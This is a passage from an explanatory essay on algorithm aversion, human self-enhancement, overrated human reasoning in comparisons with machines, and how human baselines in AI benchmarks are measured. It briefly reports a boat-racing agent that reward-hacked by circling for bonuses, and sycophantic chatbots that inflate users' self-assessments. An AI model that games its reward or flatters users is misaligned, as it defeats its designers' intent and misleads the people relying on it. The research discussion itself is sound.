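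The participants had some reason to be disappointed in the model. People who had seen no forecasts expected it to give the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got about 6 right, and people got about 2. Watching the model lowered expectations of it to about 15, which was closer to the truth, but participants then made the mistake of choosing a human forecaster, who was even less accurate. They also believed that people are better than models at learning from mistakes. That might justify forgiving a person's errors, but in the student studies nobody received feedback during the paid round, so nobody could learn from their mistakes in it.

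Dietvorst and colleagues' results are compatible with Logg and colleagues'. People who hadn't seen the model at work generally liked it at least as much as the human alternative. The aversion appeared after people had seen the model perform, which changed their opinion of A, the machine's performance. The simple threshold model assumes they know A. Seeing the model perform may also have raised m, since most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model err.

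In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, self-confidence did affect whether people chose the model. All 206 participants saw both their own forecasts and the model's, but the researchers randomly varied how forecasts were rewarded. Some people earned money for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to come within 5 or were paid according to their average error. The 20-percentile target made success easier for both the participant and the model. People with that target were more confident in themselves than the others were (3.20 compared with 2.67) but no more confident in the model, and they chose the model less often.

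Because the study randomly assigned which participants got the easy target, it gives better evidence of cause than a survey would. The result also fits the finding that people tend to rank themselves too highly on easy tasks. But participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have reported whatever level made their choice look sensible.

### Do people who overrate themselves ignore good advice?

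A more direct approach is to measure how much each person overrates herself and see whether she uses AI less. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people six difficult logic questions. For each question, they answered alone, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. The system was right on four of the six. Afterwards, participants estimated how many they had got right in the end, and the researchers grouped them by whether that estimate was too low, correct or too high:

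| | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores followed the AI less and did much worse. They would have scored 67% by copying the AI every time. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating themselves leads people to rely too little on AI.

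However, participants estimated their final scores, which already reflected whether they had taken the advice. Suppose two people each get three of the six questions right on their own, and the AI correctly answers two of the three they missed. One accepts both corrections and scores five, while the other refuses them and stays at three. If both guess that they scored four, the study counts the first as underestimating herself and the second as overestimating herself, even though they think equally well of themselves. The second person counts as an overestimator because she refused good advice, rather than refusing it because she overestimated herself.

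The last row of the table suggests that something like this happened. If the overestimators simply trusted themselves too much, they should have been better at keeping their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they were no better at this than the people who judged their scores correctly. These figures are rough, because the AI was wrong on only two questions per person. Accepting bad advice lowers a final score just as refusing good advice does, so both would push people into the overestimating group. The study could have avoided this problem by asking people how well they expected to do before showing them any advice.

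He and colleagues also tried to correct people's self-assessments. Half of the participants worked through four more questions with the right answers and explanations of their mistakes, then answered another six. Among those who had misjudged their scores, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But they didn't follow the AI significantly more or less than before. The overestimators switched to the AI's answer in 36% of disagreements, up from 31%, which could be chance.

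This is weak evidence in either direction. The lesson also showed people that the AI was wrong on two of the four questions, so it may have lowered their opinion of both the AI and themselves. And people who misjudge their scores badly on one set of questions will usually do so less on the next, with or without a lesson, because part of the first error was chance. Chance also weakens the most worrying result, that the scores of people who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55% after the lesson. They were in that group partly because they had done unusually well the first time.

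### A correlation in lie detection

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a score from a fictitious AI, on a scale from confident that it was a lie to confident that it was true. Participants gave their own score on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

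People who thought they were better than the AI departed further from its scores (rs = 0.34). This is a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. People's opinion of themselves therefore accounts for only about 12% of the variation in how they ranked on distance from the AI's scores.

Even that 12% may not be caused by self-regard. Participants compared themselves with the AI only after the task, and someone who has just overruled a machine ten times has a motive to say she is better. The AI's accuracy could also affect both measures. Participants with the 54% version thought less of the AI and had good reason to ignore it, which would produce a correlation across the whole sample even if nobody overrated themselves. The measure of departure also counts caution as disagreement, because an unsure participant who leaves her score near the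 middle ends up far from a confident AI even if she doesn't think it is wrong.

It is also doubtful that the belief was about themselves in particular. Departures were related almost as strongly to thinking that the average human beats the AI (rs = 0.29). On a scale from 1, where the AI is better, to 10, where the human is, these were the average ratings:

| | AI right 54% of the time | AI right 89% of the time |
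|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 6.51 | 5.95 |
| The average human | 6.67 | 6.06 |

People rated the average human slightly above themselves, so they showed no better-than-average effect. They seem to have overrated human lie detection in general. Research that Loconte and colleagues cite finds that ordinary people do no better than chance at it, yet participants with the 89% version still leaned towards the human side. This is what research on hard tasks would predict, and it supports the warning that overrating humans is a different mistake from overrating oneself.

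Participants did worse by departing from the AI's judgement when the AI was accurate. Given one true and one false account chosen at random, participants with the accurate AI would have scored the true one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. Participants with the inaccurate AI did about as well as that AI did alone.

To settle whether people's opinion of themselves affects their choice between their own judgement and an AI's, a researcher has to change how randomly chosen people see themselves, without changing their opinion of the AI, and watch what they do. No study described here quite manages this. The easy target in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment comes closest, and self-confidence did matter there. In Shariff and colleagues' experiment, humbler drivers demanded just as much of self-driving cars as other drivers did. The results may differ because the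 forecasters chose between themselves and the model for money, while the drivers set a standard for an imaginary ride.

### How AI changes people's opinion of themselves

So far, the question has been whether people's opinion of themselves affects how they treat AI. The influence can also run the other way. Reich and Teeny, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, showed people a piece of work, told them that either an AI or another survey participant had made it, and asked how confident they were that they could do better. The work was the same whatever the label. Answers ran from 1 to 7:

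| Work | Labelled as AI-made | Labelled as human-made |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 |

People felt more able to improve on a poem by Robert Frost when they thought a machine had written it, although their average answer was still below the middle of the scale.

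In the caption experiment, participants then wrote their own captions. Those who thought they had seen an AI's caption rated their own as funnier than other participants rated theirs. Three outside judges found no difference between the two groups' captions, so the extra confidence was unearned. It may still have been useful, since 23.5% of people were willing to write a story themselves after reading one labelled as AI-made, compared with 14.5% after reading one labelled as human-made.

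Reich and Teeny explain this as social comparison. People think AI is bad at creative work, so comparing themselves with it makes them feel good. The effect disappears for factual writing, where people think AI and humans are equally capable. People were less confident that they could do better when they heard that the author had a lot of emotional depth or authenticity. Their confidence fell just as much for a human author as for an AI, so the gap between the two labels remained. It could still narrow if people come to think more highly of AI's creative work than they did between June 2024 and February 2025, when Reich and Teeny collected their data.

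Comparison with AI can also make people think less of their own work. In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) report five experiments with 1,722 people on personal advice, such as relationship advice. People who read ChatGPT's advice before writing their own rated their own as less authentic.

A chatbot can raise people's opinion of themselves by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that talking to sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence. If self-enhancement raises the standard people set for AI, a flattering chatbot should make its users more reluctant to let AI replace their judgement. But people also enjoy flattery and may trust a chatbot that flatters them, so the net effect is unclear.

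### The average attitude to AI

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 place these experiments in a wider context. In one of them, Zehnle and colleagues combined 440 effect sizes and found a small average preference against AI (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a random person responding to an AI would be more favourable than a random person responding to the alternative about 44% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. That difference is far too small to call people averse to AI in general.

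Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis helps explain why the results vary so much. They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise, people tend to prefer a human. Estimating airline passenger numbers meets both conditions, which fits the 88% who chose the algorithm over a stranger.

Beliefs about capability belong in H and A, and the demand for personal treatment belongs in m. Much of that demand is reasonable, since a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses needs a doctor who notices it. Self-enhancement might add to the demand if people overrate how unusual they are, but that is a guess. An average across so many studies can't show how much of the resistance comes from people overrating themselves.

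### Relying on AI too much

There is plenty of evidence that people rely on AI too much, which would be surprising if self-enhancement generally made them hold it to too high a standard. In He and colleagues' study, many people gave up a right answer because the AI disagreed, even among those who judged their scores correctly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it too readily, even against the information in front of them or their own interests. In another experiment, by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

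People can also overrate themselves while relying on AI. Koch reports that Fernandes and colleagues gave participants logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with or without a language model to help. In the first of two experiments, with 246 people, using the model raised scores by about 3 points, but those who used it overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

Self-enhancement can also lead people to accept AI, which complicates the hypothesis that it makes them reject it. A person who overrates her ability to spot mistakes may accept an AI's work because she is sure she would notice any errors. The insurance clerk described earlier gets 70 claims right, thinks she gets 80 and turned down a program that gets 76. If her employer now offers the program as an assistant whose work she checks, she accepts, because she believes she would catch half of its 24 mistakes,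 for a total of 88, which is above even her old threshold of 87. If she really catches only 4, the office gets 80 right. That is better than she did alone but 8 fewer than she expects, and that expectation may lead her to check less carefully.

The same vanity led her to refuse the program as a replacement and to trust it too much as an assistant. But self-confidence can also make people more careful. Koch cites a survey of 319 office and professional workers by Lee and colleagues. Workers with more confidence in their own abilities reported thinking more critically about AI output, while those with more trust in AI reported doing so less. Self-enhancement could bias these self-reports, however.

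The direction of the bias may therefore depend on whether people see the AI as a rival or as their own tool. Letting people adjust an algorithm, as Dietvorst and colleagues later did, may make them more willing to use it partly because they come to see it as a tool rather than a rival. An experiment could test this by asking people how well they expect to do alone, then offering the same AI to some as a replacement and to others as an assistant.

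## Overrated human reasoning in judgements about machines

Participants in Loconte and colleagues' lie-detection experiment seemed to overrate people in general, not just themselves. Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" covers this sort of mistake, although he coined it for an argument about chimpanzees.

### A term from the study of animal minds

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), Buckner traced the deadlock partly to how the term is defined. Both sides agreed that chimpanzees respond sensibly to what others can see when competing, but mostly don't when cooperating. Some researchers counted the success in competition as a form of theory of mind. Sceptics, notably Povinelli, required an ability to reason about mental states across many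 kinds of situations. Yet Povinelli also conceded that people don't use this ability in most everyday interactions, so the chimpanzees were failing a standard that humans seldom meet.

Buckner distinguishes typical human performance from the best that humans can do. Holding animals to the typical level is human-centred but sometimes defensible. Anthropofabulation means holding them to an inflated level while believing it is typical. Suppose ordinary people guess a stranger's intentions correctly 60% of the time, but a researcher thinks they manage 90%. If she decides that only an animal scoring 90% "really" understands intentions, she is setting a standard that most people would also fail, though she is unlikely to test them.

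An exaggerated view of humans can also lead people to overlook unfair test conditions. In some studies, children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. Someone who believes that human reasoning works equally well anywhere has little reason to suspect that sitting on the lap affected the children's performance.

Buckner takes his remedy from David Hume, who wanted philosophers to explain the same mental operation in the same way in people and animals. This means being as sceptical about the human's performance as about the animal's. Buckner accepts that biased reasoning can still reach the right answer. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, critiques like his also depend on claims about what researchers in the field believe and do. Establishing how common the mistake is would take a survey rather than a few well-chosen examples.

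### Four complaints about neural networks

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) applied the idea to four arguments that deep neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, don't work like human minds.

Some critics complain that networks need too many examples. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, whereas its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. Buckner replies that people undercount human examples. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and her brain may replay the experience during sleep, so he counts this as tens of thousands of examples instead of one. At the ten to twelve images per second that he takes as the frame rate of human vision, ten minutes provides only about 6,000 or 7,000 views, and these probably teach a baby less than single views of 7,000 different toys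 would. The rest of Buckner's tens of thousands must come from replay, and nobody knows how much replay occurs. Lee's brain would have had to replay every game 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total.

Buckner's argument about where an adult's quick learning comes from is stronger. An adult can learn to draw an unfamiliar letter from one example, but only after years of practice with other letters, which critics don't count.

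Critics also point to adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network. Noise invisible to people made one network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner cites experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on such images did well on ordinary ones. The noise therefore contains patterns that help to classify things, and the network may be detecting something that people can't see. That is a good reply to the charge that the network has learned nothing real, but Buckner agrees that the security problem remains. A car that misread an altered stop sign as a speed limit would still endanger its passengers.

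Another example is reward hacking, in which a system collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. Buckner compares it with people who played *Fallout 4* by building and dismantling copper statues for twelve hours to gain experience points. Nobody concludes that the players misunderstood the game. The comparison shows that humans exploit rewards too, but not how often, which a business deciding whether to employ a person or a program would want to know.

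The remaining complaint, that networks are black boxes, deserves a longer look because psychologists have since tested how people apply it.

AI has advanced beyond the systems in these examples. Buckner wrote mainly about image classifiers and game-playing programs, and deliberately left out language models. He defended the classifiers partly on the grounds that they had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "this looks a bit like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". That defence doesn't apply to a model that replies in sentences. His claims about people are less dated, since humans learn and chase rewards much as they did in 2021. He can still accuse critics of overrating humans, but each new system needs to be checked for faults that humans don't share.

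### An unfair test and its repair

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) offers a more practical way to keep such comparisons fair. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall, and that they drop toys because their hands are clumsy.

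One of Firestone's examples is an apparent difference in kind between people and neural networks that came from the design of the test. Ullman and colleagues found that people could recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph showing its cockpit and a wheel, but that their accuracy fell sharply when the piece got slightly smaller. The accuracy of neural networks declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that humans recognise things by distinct features and networks don't. However, they had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing a network, its accuracy fell sharply as well, although people and networks still relied on different parts of the picture.

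Fairer conditions don't always rescue the machine. Firestone also describes nine networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. He looked for an unfair condition that might explain the failure and didn't find one. (These were image networks of an older kind, so the result says little about current AI.)

Similar problems occur with language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the models get no examples. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), language model researchers use Firestone's distinction almost entirely to explain away good results, though it applies equally to bad ones.

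### Do people know why they decided?

It is hard to say why a large network with billions of parameters gave a particular answer. Buckner replies that people's decisions are also hard to explain, but people don't notice because they can nearly always come up with a reason. He distinguishes the cause of a decision from its justification, and argues that people mistake their justifications for reports of the cause.

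His best evidence is choice blindness. An experimenter asks someone to choose between two options, distracts her, hands her the one she rejected and asks why she chose it. Most people readily give reasons, often without noticing the switch. Those reasons can't have caused their choice, because they chose the other option. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated do something similar. If an experimenter shows the instruction "get up and walk" only to the hemisphere that doesn't handle speech, the patient gets up and may then explain that he wanted a Coke from the kitchen.

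These experiments show that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not that they usually do, because the experimenters deliberately hid the real cause. A radiologist who says that a dark line made her suspect a fracture may well be right about her own thinking, and a colleague could check by covering the line and asking her again.

A judge's stated reasons are also useful even if they didn't cause her decision. Whether she thought of them before or after deciding on a sentence, a lawyer can check them against the law and ask why a similar defendant got a lighter one. Engineers can run the same case through a program a thousand times, changing one fact each time, to see what alters the result. Nobody can do this with a judge, because she would remember the previous hearing. Humans and machines are therefore opaque in different ways, and Buckner's conclusion that people share any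 fundamental problem networks have is too simple for someone who has to choose between them.

Language models now give reasons in words, as people do, so their reasons are open to the same doubt. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had three AI models solve puzzles made of coloured grids and state the rule they had used. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the model's answer followed from its stated rule. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the model used that rule to reach its answer.

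### Why a judge seems easier to understand than an algorithm

People ask algorithms for more explanation than they ask of humans. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, told about 200 people in each of three experiments about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the decision-maker should have to explain itself. In this table, d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations:

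| Decision | Human | Algorithm | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's estimate of the risk that an offender will reoffend | 5.17 | 5.79 | 0.59 |
| A recruiter's assessment of video interviews | 4.73 | 5.66 | 0.73 |
| A radiologist's reading of medical scans | 5.43 | 5.77 | 0.36 |

People wanted explanations from everybody, but more from the algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people think they already understand human decisions because they imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that the judge does the same. They tested this with 400 participants:

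1. They told half of the participants that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and the other half that ordinary people are very bad at it.
2. Participants rated how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, makes the prediction.
3. They tried to explain the process step by step, writing "GAP" wherever they got stuck.
4. They rated their understanding again.

| Average understanding (1 to 7) | Judge | Algorithm |
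|---|---|---|
| Before explaining, told that people are good at it | 4.64 | 3.96 |
| Before explaining, told that people are bad at it | 3.76 | 3.99 |
| After explaining, told that people are good at it | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| After explaining, told that people are bad at it | 3.29 | 3.08 |

People who had heard that the task was easy for ordinary people rated their understanding of the judge higher (d = 0.48), but their ratings for the algorithm hardly changed (d = 0.02). If the message had made the subject as a whole seem easier, both ratings should have risen. After people had to explain the process, everyone's ratings fell to about the same level, which suggests that their higher ratings for the judge had reflected an illusion of understanding. These ratings are self-reports, so they can't show how much people actually knew about judges.

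In another experiment, again with 400 people, some participants first wrote about how different they were from a radiologist. Their claimed understanding of how radiologists read scans averaged 3.25, compared with 4.17 among people who hadn't done the exercise (d = 0.51). Writing about how they differed from an algorithm made no significant difference to how well people claimed to understand it. People claimed to understand the radiologist much better than the algorithm only if they hadn't done the exercise.

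People trust human decision-makers more than algorithms partly because they feel they understand humans better. When 300 people imagined that a company had rejected them for a job, they trusted a recruiter's decision more than an algorithm's (4.05 versus 2.88). Their greater sense of understanding the recruiter statistically accounted for about 37% of that gap.

### Doctors, skin cancer and a diagram

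*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found the same illusion in medicine. The research included five experiments with 2,699 people and a field study with online advertisements. Some of the figures come from Cadario (2020), a poster on an earlier version of the research with 2,296 people.

Participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, then explained the process and rated their understanding again. Explaining lowered the ratings more for the doctor (from 5.08 to 4.52) than for the algorithm (from 3.99 to 3.83), but more than 60% of the gap between them remained. In Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments, the gap had practically disappeared. Some of the extra understanding that people claim to have of the doctor may be real in this case, since most of them have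 heard a doctor explain a diagnosis.

The researchers then showed some people a simple diagram of the process, such as one in which a photograph of a mole is compared with harmless and cancerous moles. Without a diagram, people were more willing to use a doctor than an algorithm by 0.57 points out of 7 in one study and 1.08 in another. With a diagram, the gaps shrank to 0.01 and 0.58, and willingness to use the doctor didn't fall. But in the study where a gap remained, people who saw the diagram still preferred the doctor, even though they claimed to understand the algorithm almost as well. As with the recruiter, a feeling of understanding explains some of the preference for humans, but much of it remains unexplained.

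In the field study, Google displayed advertisements for a skin cancer app. A version that said the algorithm compared the shape, size and colour of moles attracted clicks 6.36% of the time, compared with 3.29% for a version that only said it checked for cancerous moles (d = 0.38). The first version was also a more informative advertisement, and clicking on an advertisement is very different from trusting a diagnosis.

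Making people feel that they understand an algorithm isn't necessarily good for them. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis in which non-experts tended to trust an AI's advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the mistakes. Buckner cites an experiment with a program that played the video game *Frogger*, in which people preferred explanations modelled on human players' comments over more accurate accounts of the program's decisions. People can therefore be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them judge when to be careful.

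### When machines should explain more

These experiments reveal a double standard in which people excuse humans from explaining themselves, partly because they think they already know how humans decide. Some of the extra demand on the algorithm therefore comes from an inflated opinion of the human, although in the threshold model it looks like m, a margin for machines. Correcting that opinion would not necessarily make people more lenient toward algorithms, since they might demand more from judges instead.

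People also have respectable reasons for asking more of a machine. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain a recommendation can't care for patients effectively and respectfully, even if the AI behind it is reliable. Chan would allow black-box AI only for patients in dire situations or where the doctor can confirm the result independently. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* warns of a return to paternalism, with patients expected to accept a treatment without hearing the reasons for it.

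The philosopher Alex John London has objected that doctors already prescribe lithium although nobody can explain why it works. A doctor can tell the patient that lithium has helped people like her, but the doctor could say the same of an AI with a good record on similar patients, so this can't justify treating lithium and the AI differently. The worry about paternalism applies just as much to a doctor who gives no reasons. Asking more of the machine is fair where a human would give a better explanation, as a doctor who takes the time to talk through a choice often does, but it is hard to defend where the patient only imagines that she knows what the doctor was thinking.

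### Overrating machines and undervaluing people

Other writers think the more serious mistake is being too impressed by machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, argues that beating humans on a test named after an ability isn't the same as beating them at the ability. She mentions a system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by noticing whether the picture included a ruler. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she recalls Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's face. Exam designers also assume that test-takers reach answers the way humans do, so a machine's score may be weaker evidence of ability than a medical student's.

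The grid puzzle study, which Mitchell worked on, provides some evidence for her view. OpenAI's o3 model got about 76% of the puzzles right when it received the grids as numbers, compared with 73% for people. But around 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. Some models, for instance, sorted shapes by the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colours.

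The human figure is uncertain, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct answers. People also saw coloured pictures instead of numbers, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts with numbers. When o3 was given pictures, it solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%, so in this case its score understated its ability to find the rules. The models date from 2025. Mitchell's argument is about how much a score proves, and it doesn't show that a current model lacks any particular ability.

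Mitchell and Buckner could both be right, because overrating a machine raises A, its supposed performance, and overrating humans raises H, their supposed performance. A manager who overrates a program and her clerks by ten points each will still choose correctly between them, but only because the two errors happen to be equal.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the comparison itself, arguing that calling a system "superhuman" because it outperforms people at many tasks treats a person as a machine for completing tasks. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves out playing with one's children and everything else that nobody pays for. If people come to think of themselves as task-completing machines, they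 will undervalue humans.

Vallor also holds that AI has no consciousness or feelings. Her objection doesn't depend on this, because a high exam score wouldn't make even a conscious machine a better friend. Her objection also allows narrow comparisons, such as a hospital comparing how accurately radiologists and programs read scans. But the hospital would be wrong to conclude from accuracy alone that the program is better than a radiologist, who also advises colleagues and notices when a doctor has ordered the wrong scan. People can understand their own decisions less well than they think and still do a great deal that no test measures.

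### Pride in humanity, or a different mistake?

Overrating humans might be a form of self-enhancement in which people flatter their own group. Buckner comes close to saying this when he links anthropofabulation to people's exaggerated opinion of their own rationality. He cites research by Malle, Knobe and Nelson, which found that people tend to explain their own behaviour by what they believed and wanted, and other people's by background, personality or circumstances. If people explain animals and machines the way they explain other people, humans would look thoughtful and everything else would look mechanical. But that research compared people with people, so extending it to machines is a guess.

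Two other explanations don't depend on pride in humanity. People may assume that anyone who seems similar to them has a mind like theirs, so their inflated view of themselves extends to judges and doctors. Or they may not know how often humans make mistakes. In Moore and Healy's model, people overestimate others' scores on hard tests without wanting to flatter them.

The evidence on opacity favours projection over pride in humanity. People lost the illusion of understanding a radiologist after listing the ways they differed from her. That exercise shouldn't have reduced their pride, because she was still just as human. The evidence is less clear for recruiters. People who had listed their differences from a recruiter still claimed to understand one better than an algorithm (4.58 against 4.09) and trusted one more (3.63 against 2.88). That could be pride, but people may also have sensible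 doubts about an algorithm that judges them from a video.

Researchers could separate the explanations by asking some people how often doctors misread scans, and asking others the same question after mentioning that a machine can do the job. People who just don't know the error rate should give similar answers either way, whereas people who are defending humanity should give lower estimates when the machine is mentioned. Pride should also inflate ratings of abilities that people prize, such as reasoning, more than ratings of copying out serial numbers. This effect should grow when people hear that AI has overtaken them, as individual self-enhancement did after bad news about intelligence in an experiment that Zell and colleagues cite. Projection instead predicts that people will overrate whoever seems most like them, whether or not a machine is involved.

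Researchers could also test whether people overrate humans out of ignorance by telling them the true human error rate. If ignorance is the cause, their estimates of human accuracy should fall to the true level. They might still hold the machine to a high standard, because they could have good reasons for wanting it to outperform humans by some margin, so researchers would have to ask about the humans and the machine separately.

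## How human scores in AI evaluations are measured

AI evaluations measure the human error rate with a human baseline. The baseline depends on whom researchers test, what they pay, how long they allow, which questions they ask, how they combine the answers and who decides what is correct. A mistake in any of these choices can make the human score too high, which favors humans in the comparison and raises H in the threshold model, or too low, which favors machines.

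A well-known case is SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks from 2019. By 2023, the best systems beat the human baseline on six of them, and people were calling the systems superhuman. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where the human scores had come from. Here are four of them:

| Task | Questions people answered | How researchers combined the answers | People | Best system |
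|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 100, or 3% of the test | Majority of 5 people | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 500, or 17% | Majority of 5 people | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences) | All 166 | Majority of 4 people | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 300, or 21% | Average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |

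The systems answered the whole test each time. They are long out of date, but researchers still face the same choices when measuring human performance.

### Who takes the test

SuperGLUE measured human performance on six of its ten tasks by hiring online workers, letting them practise on 30 examples and keeping only those who did at least as well as the median worker. The resulting score is too high if it is meant to represent people in general, but reasonable if the aim is to measure how well people do once they understand the task.

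The human testers for ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games without instructions, were members of the public with no special training. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well AI models choose experiments in AI research, instead compared the models with 24 hired experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts and the models worked on the same eight problems, and the same AI assistant wrote the code for both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

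The number of people a baseline needs depends on the size of the gap between human and AI scores. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports individual scores for three people on 85 visual puzzles. They got 97.6%, 96.5% and 94.1%, while the best model in the study, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Three people are enough to establish a gap that large, especially since their scores are so similar, but they would be too few for a comparison as close as the one on BoolQ.

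### Pay, time and effort

Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay made some human scores too low. Workers on ReCoRD, another reading task in SuperGLUE, earned $3.60 an hour, and people scored 91.7 against the best system's 96.4. Workers paid that little have good reason to hurry, and their careless mistakes make the system look better by comparison. But pay can't explain everything, because people scored lower on BoolQ, where they earned $23.75 an hour. The tasks differ in difficulty, so we can't tell from these figures how much higher pay would have improved the scores. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same questions to groups on different pay.

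Time limits can have the same effect. People who took SQuAD, a reading test from the same period, were advised to answer five questions every two minutes. At that pace, someone may have missed the right phrase when a second reading would have turned it up.

The ARC Prize Foundation paid participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they beat, and allowed them up to 30 minutes per game (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most failed attempts ended before time ran out. Some participants may have been stuck, but others may have moved on because the next game seemed an easier way to earn $5. If so, the test understates what people could do with a stronger incentive.

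The foundation also discarded the sessions of people who rushed through the games with little effort, and it didn't count attempts of 30 moves or fewer. Both exclusions raise the human success rate. The exclusions are defensible because people who don't try reveal little about their ability, but a business that wants to know how often its staff will finish a task should include the attempts they abandon.

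Jaffe and Sherburn did more than most researchers to motivate their experts, paying each one to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, including salary and computing, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. The experts and the model had the same computing budget, but Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the model might do better if its total budget matched the experts'.

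### Which questions count

When people answer only a small sample of a benchmark's questions, their score can be too high or too low by chance. With 100 questions, a score of 89% can be off by about 6 points in either direction. The best system beat the human score on BoolQ by 3.4 points, a lead that could easily have come from which 100 questions people happened to get.

Researchers sometimes choose questions because models get them wrong, which makes humans look better by comparison. Suppose a person and a model each get 90 out of 100 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the ten questions the model missed, the model scores 0 out of 10 and the person scores about 9.

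Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a milder version of this method in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wanted questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Most of the 18 models they later tested were newer than those five, so the filter was less unfair to the models tested. However, newer models may share some of the older ones' weaknesses.

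Kelly and colleagues then checked whether the questions really were easy. They gave each of 315 questions to four people, who got 80.3% right on average. They removed the 64 questions that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly, then removed others for ambiguity and other faults, which left 136. People had scored 90.8% on those.

Part of that rise is an illusion, because the same answers decided which questions stayed and what the human score was. Imagine that all the questions are equally hard and everyone has an 80% chance on each. All four people get a question right with probability

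0.8⁴ = 41%

and exactly three do with probability

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 41%

Half of the remaining questions therefore have a human score of 100% and half have 75%, for an average of 87.5%. Four new people would still score 80% on these questions. Real questions vary in difficulty, so some of the rise from 80.3% to 90.8% is genuine. Researchers can avoid the problem by using one group of people to choose the questions and another to set the baseline.

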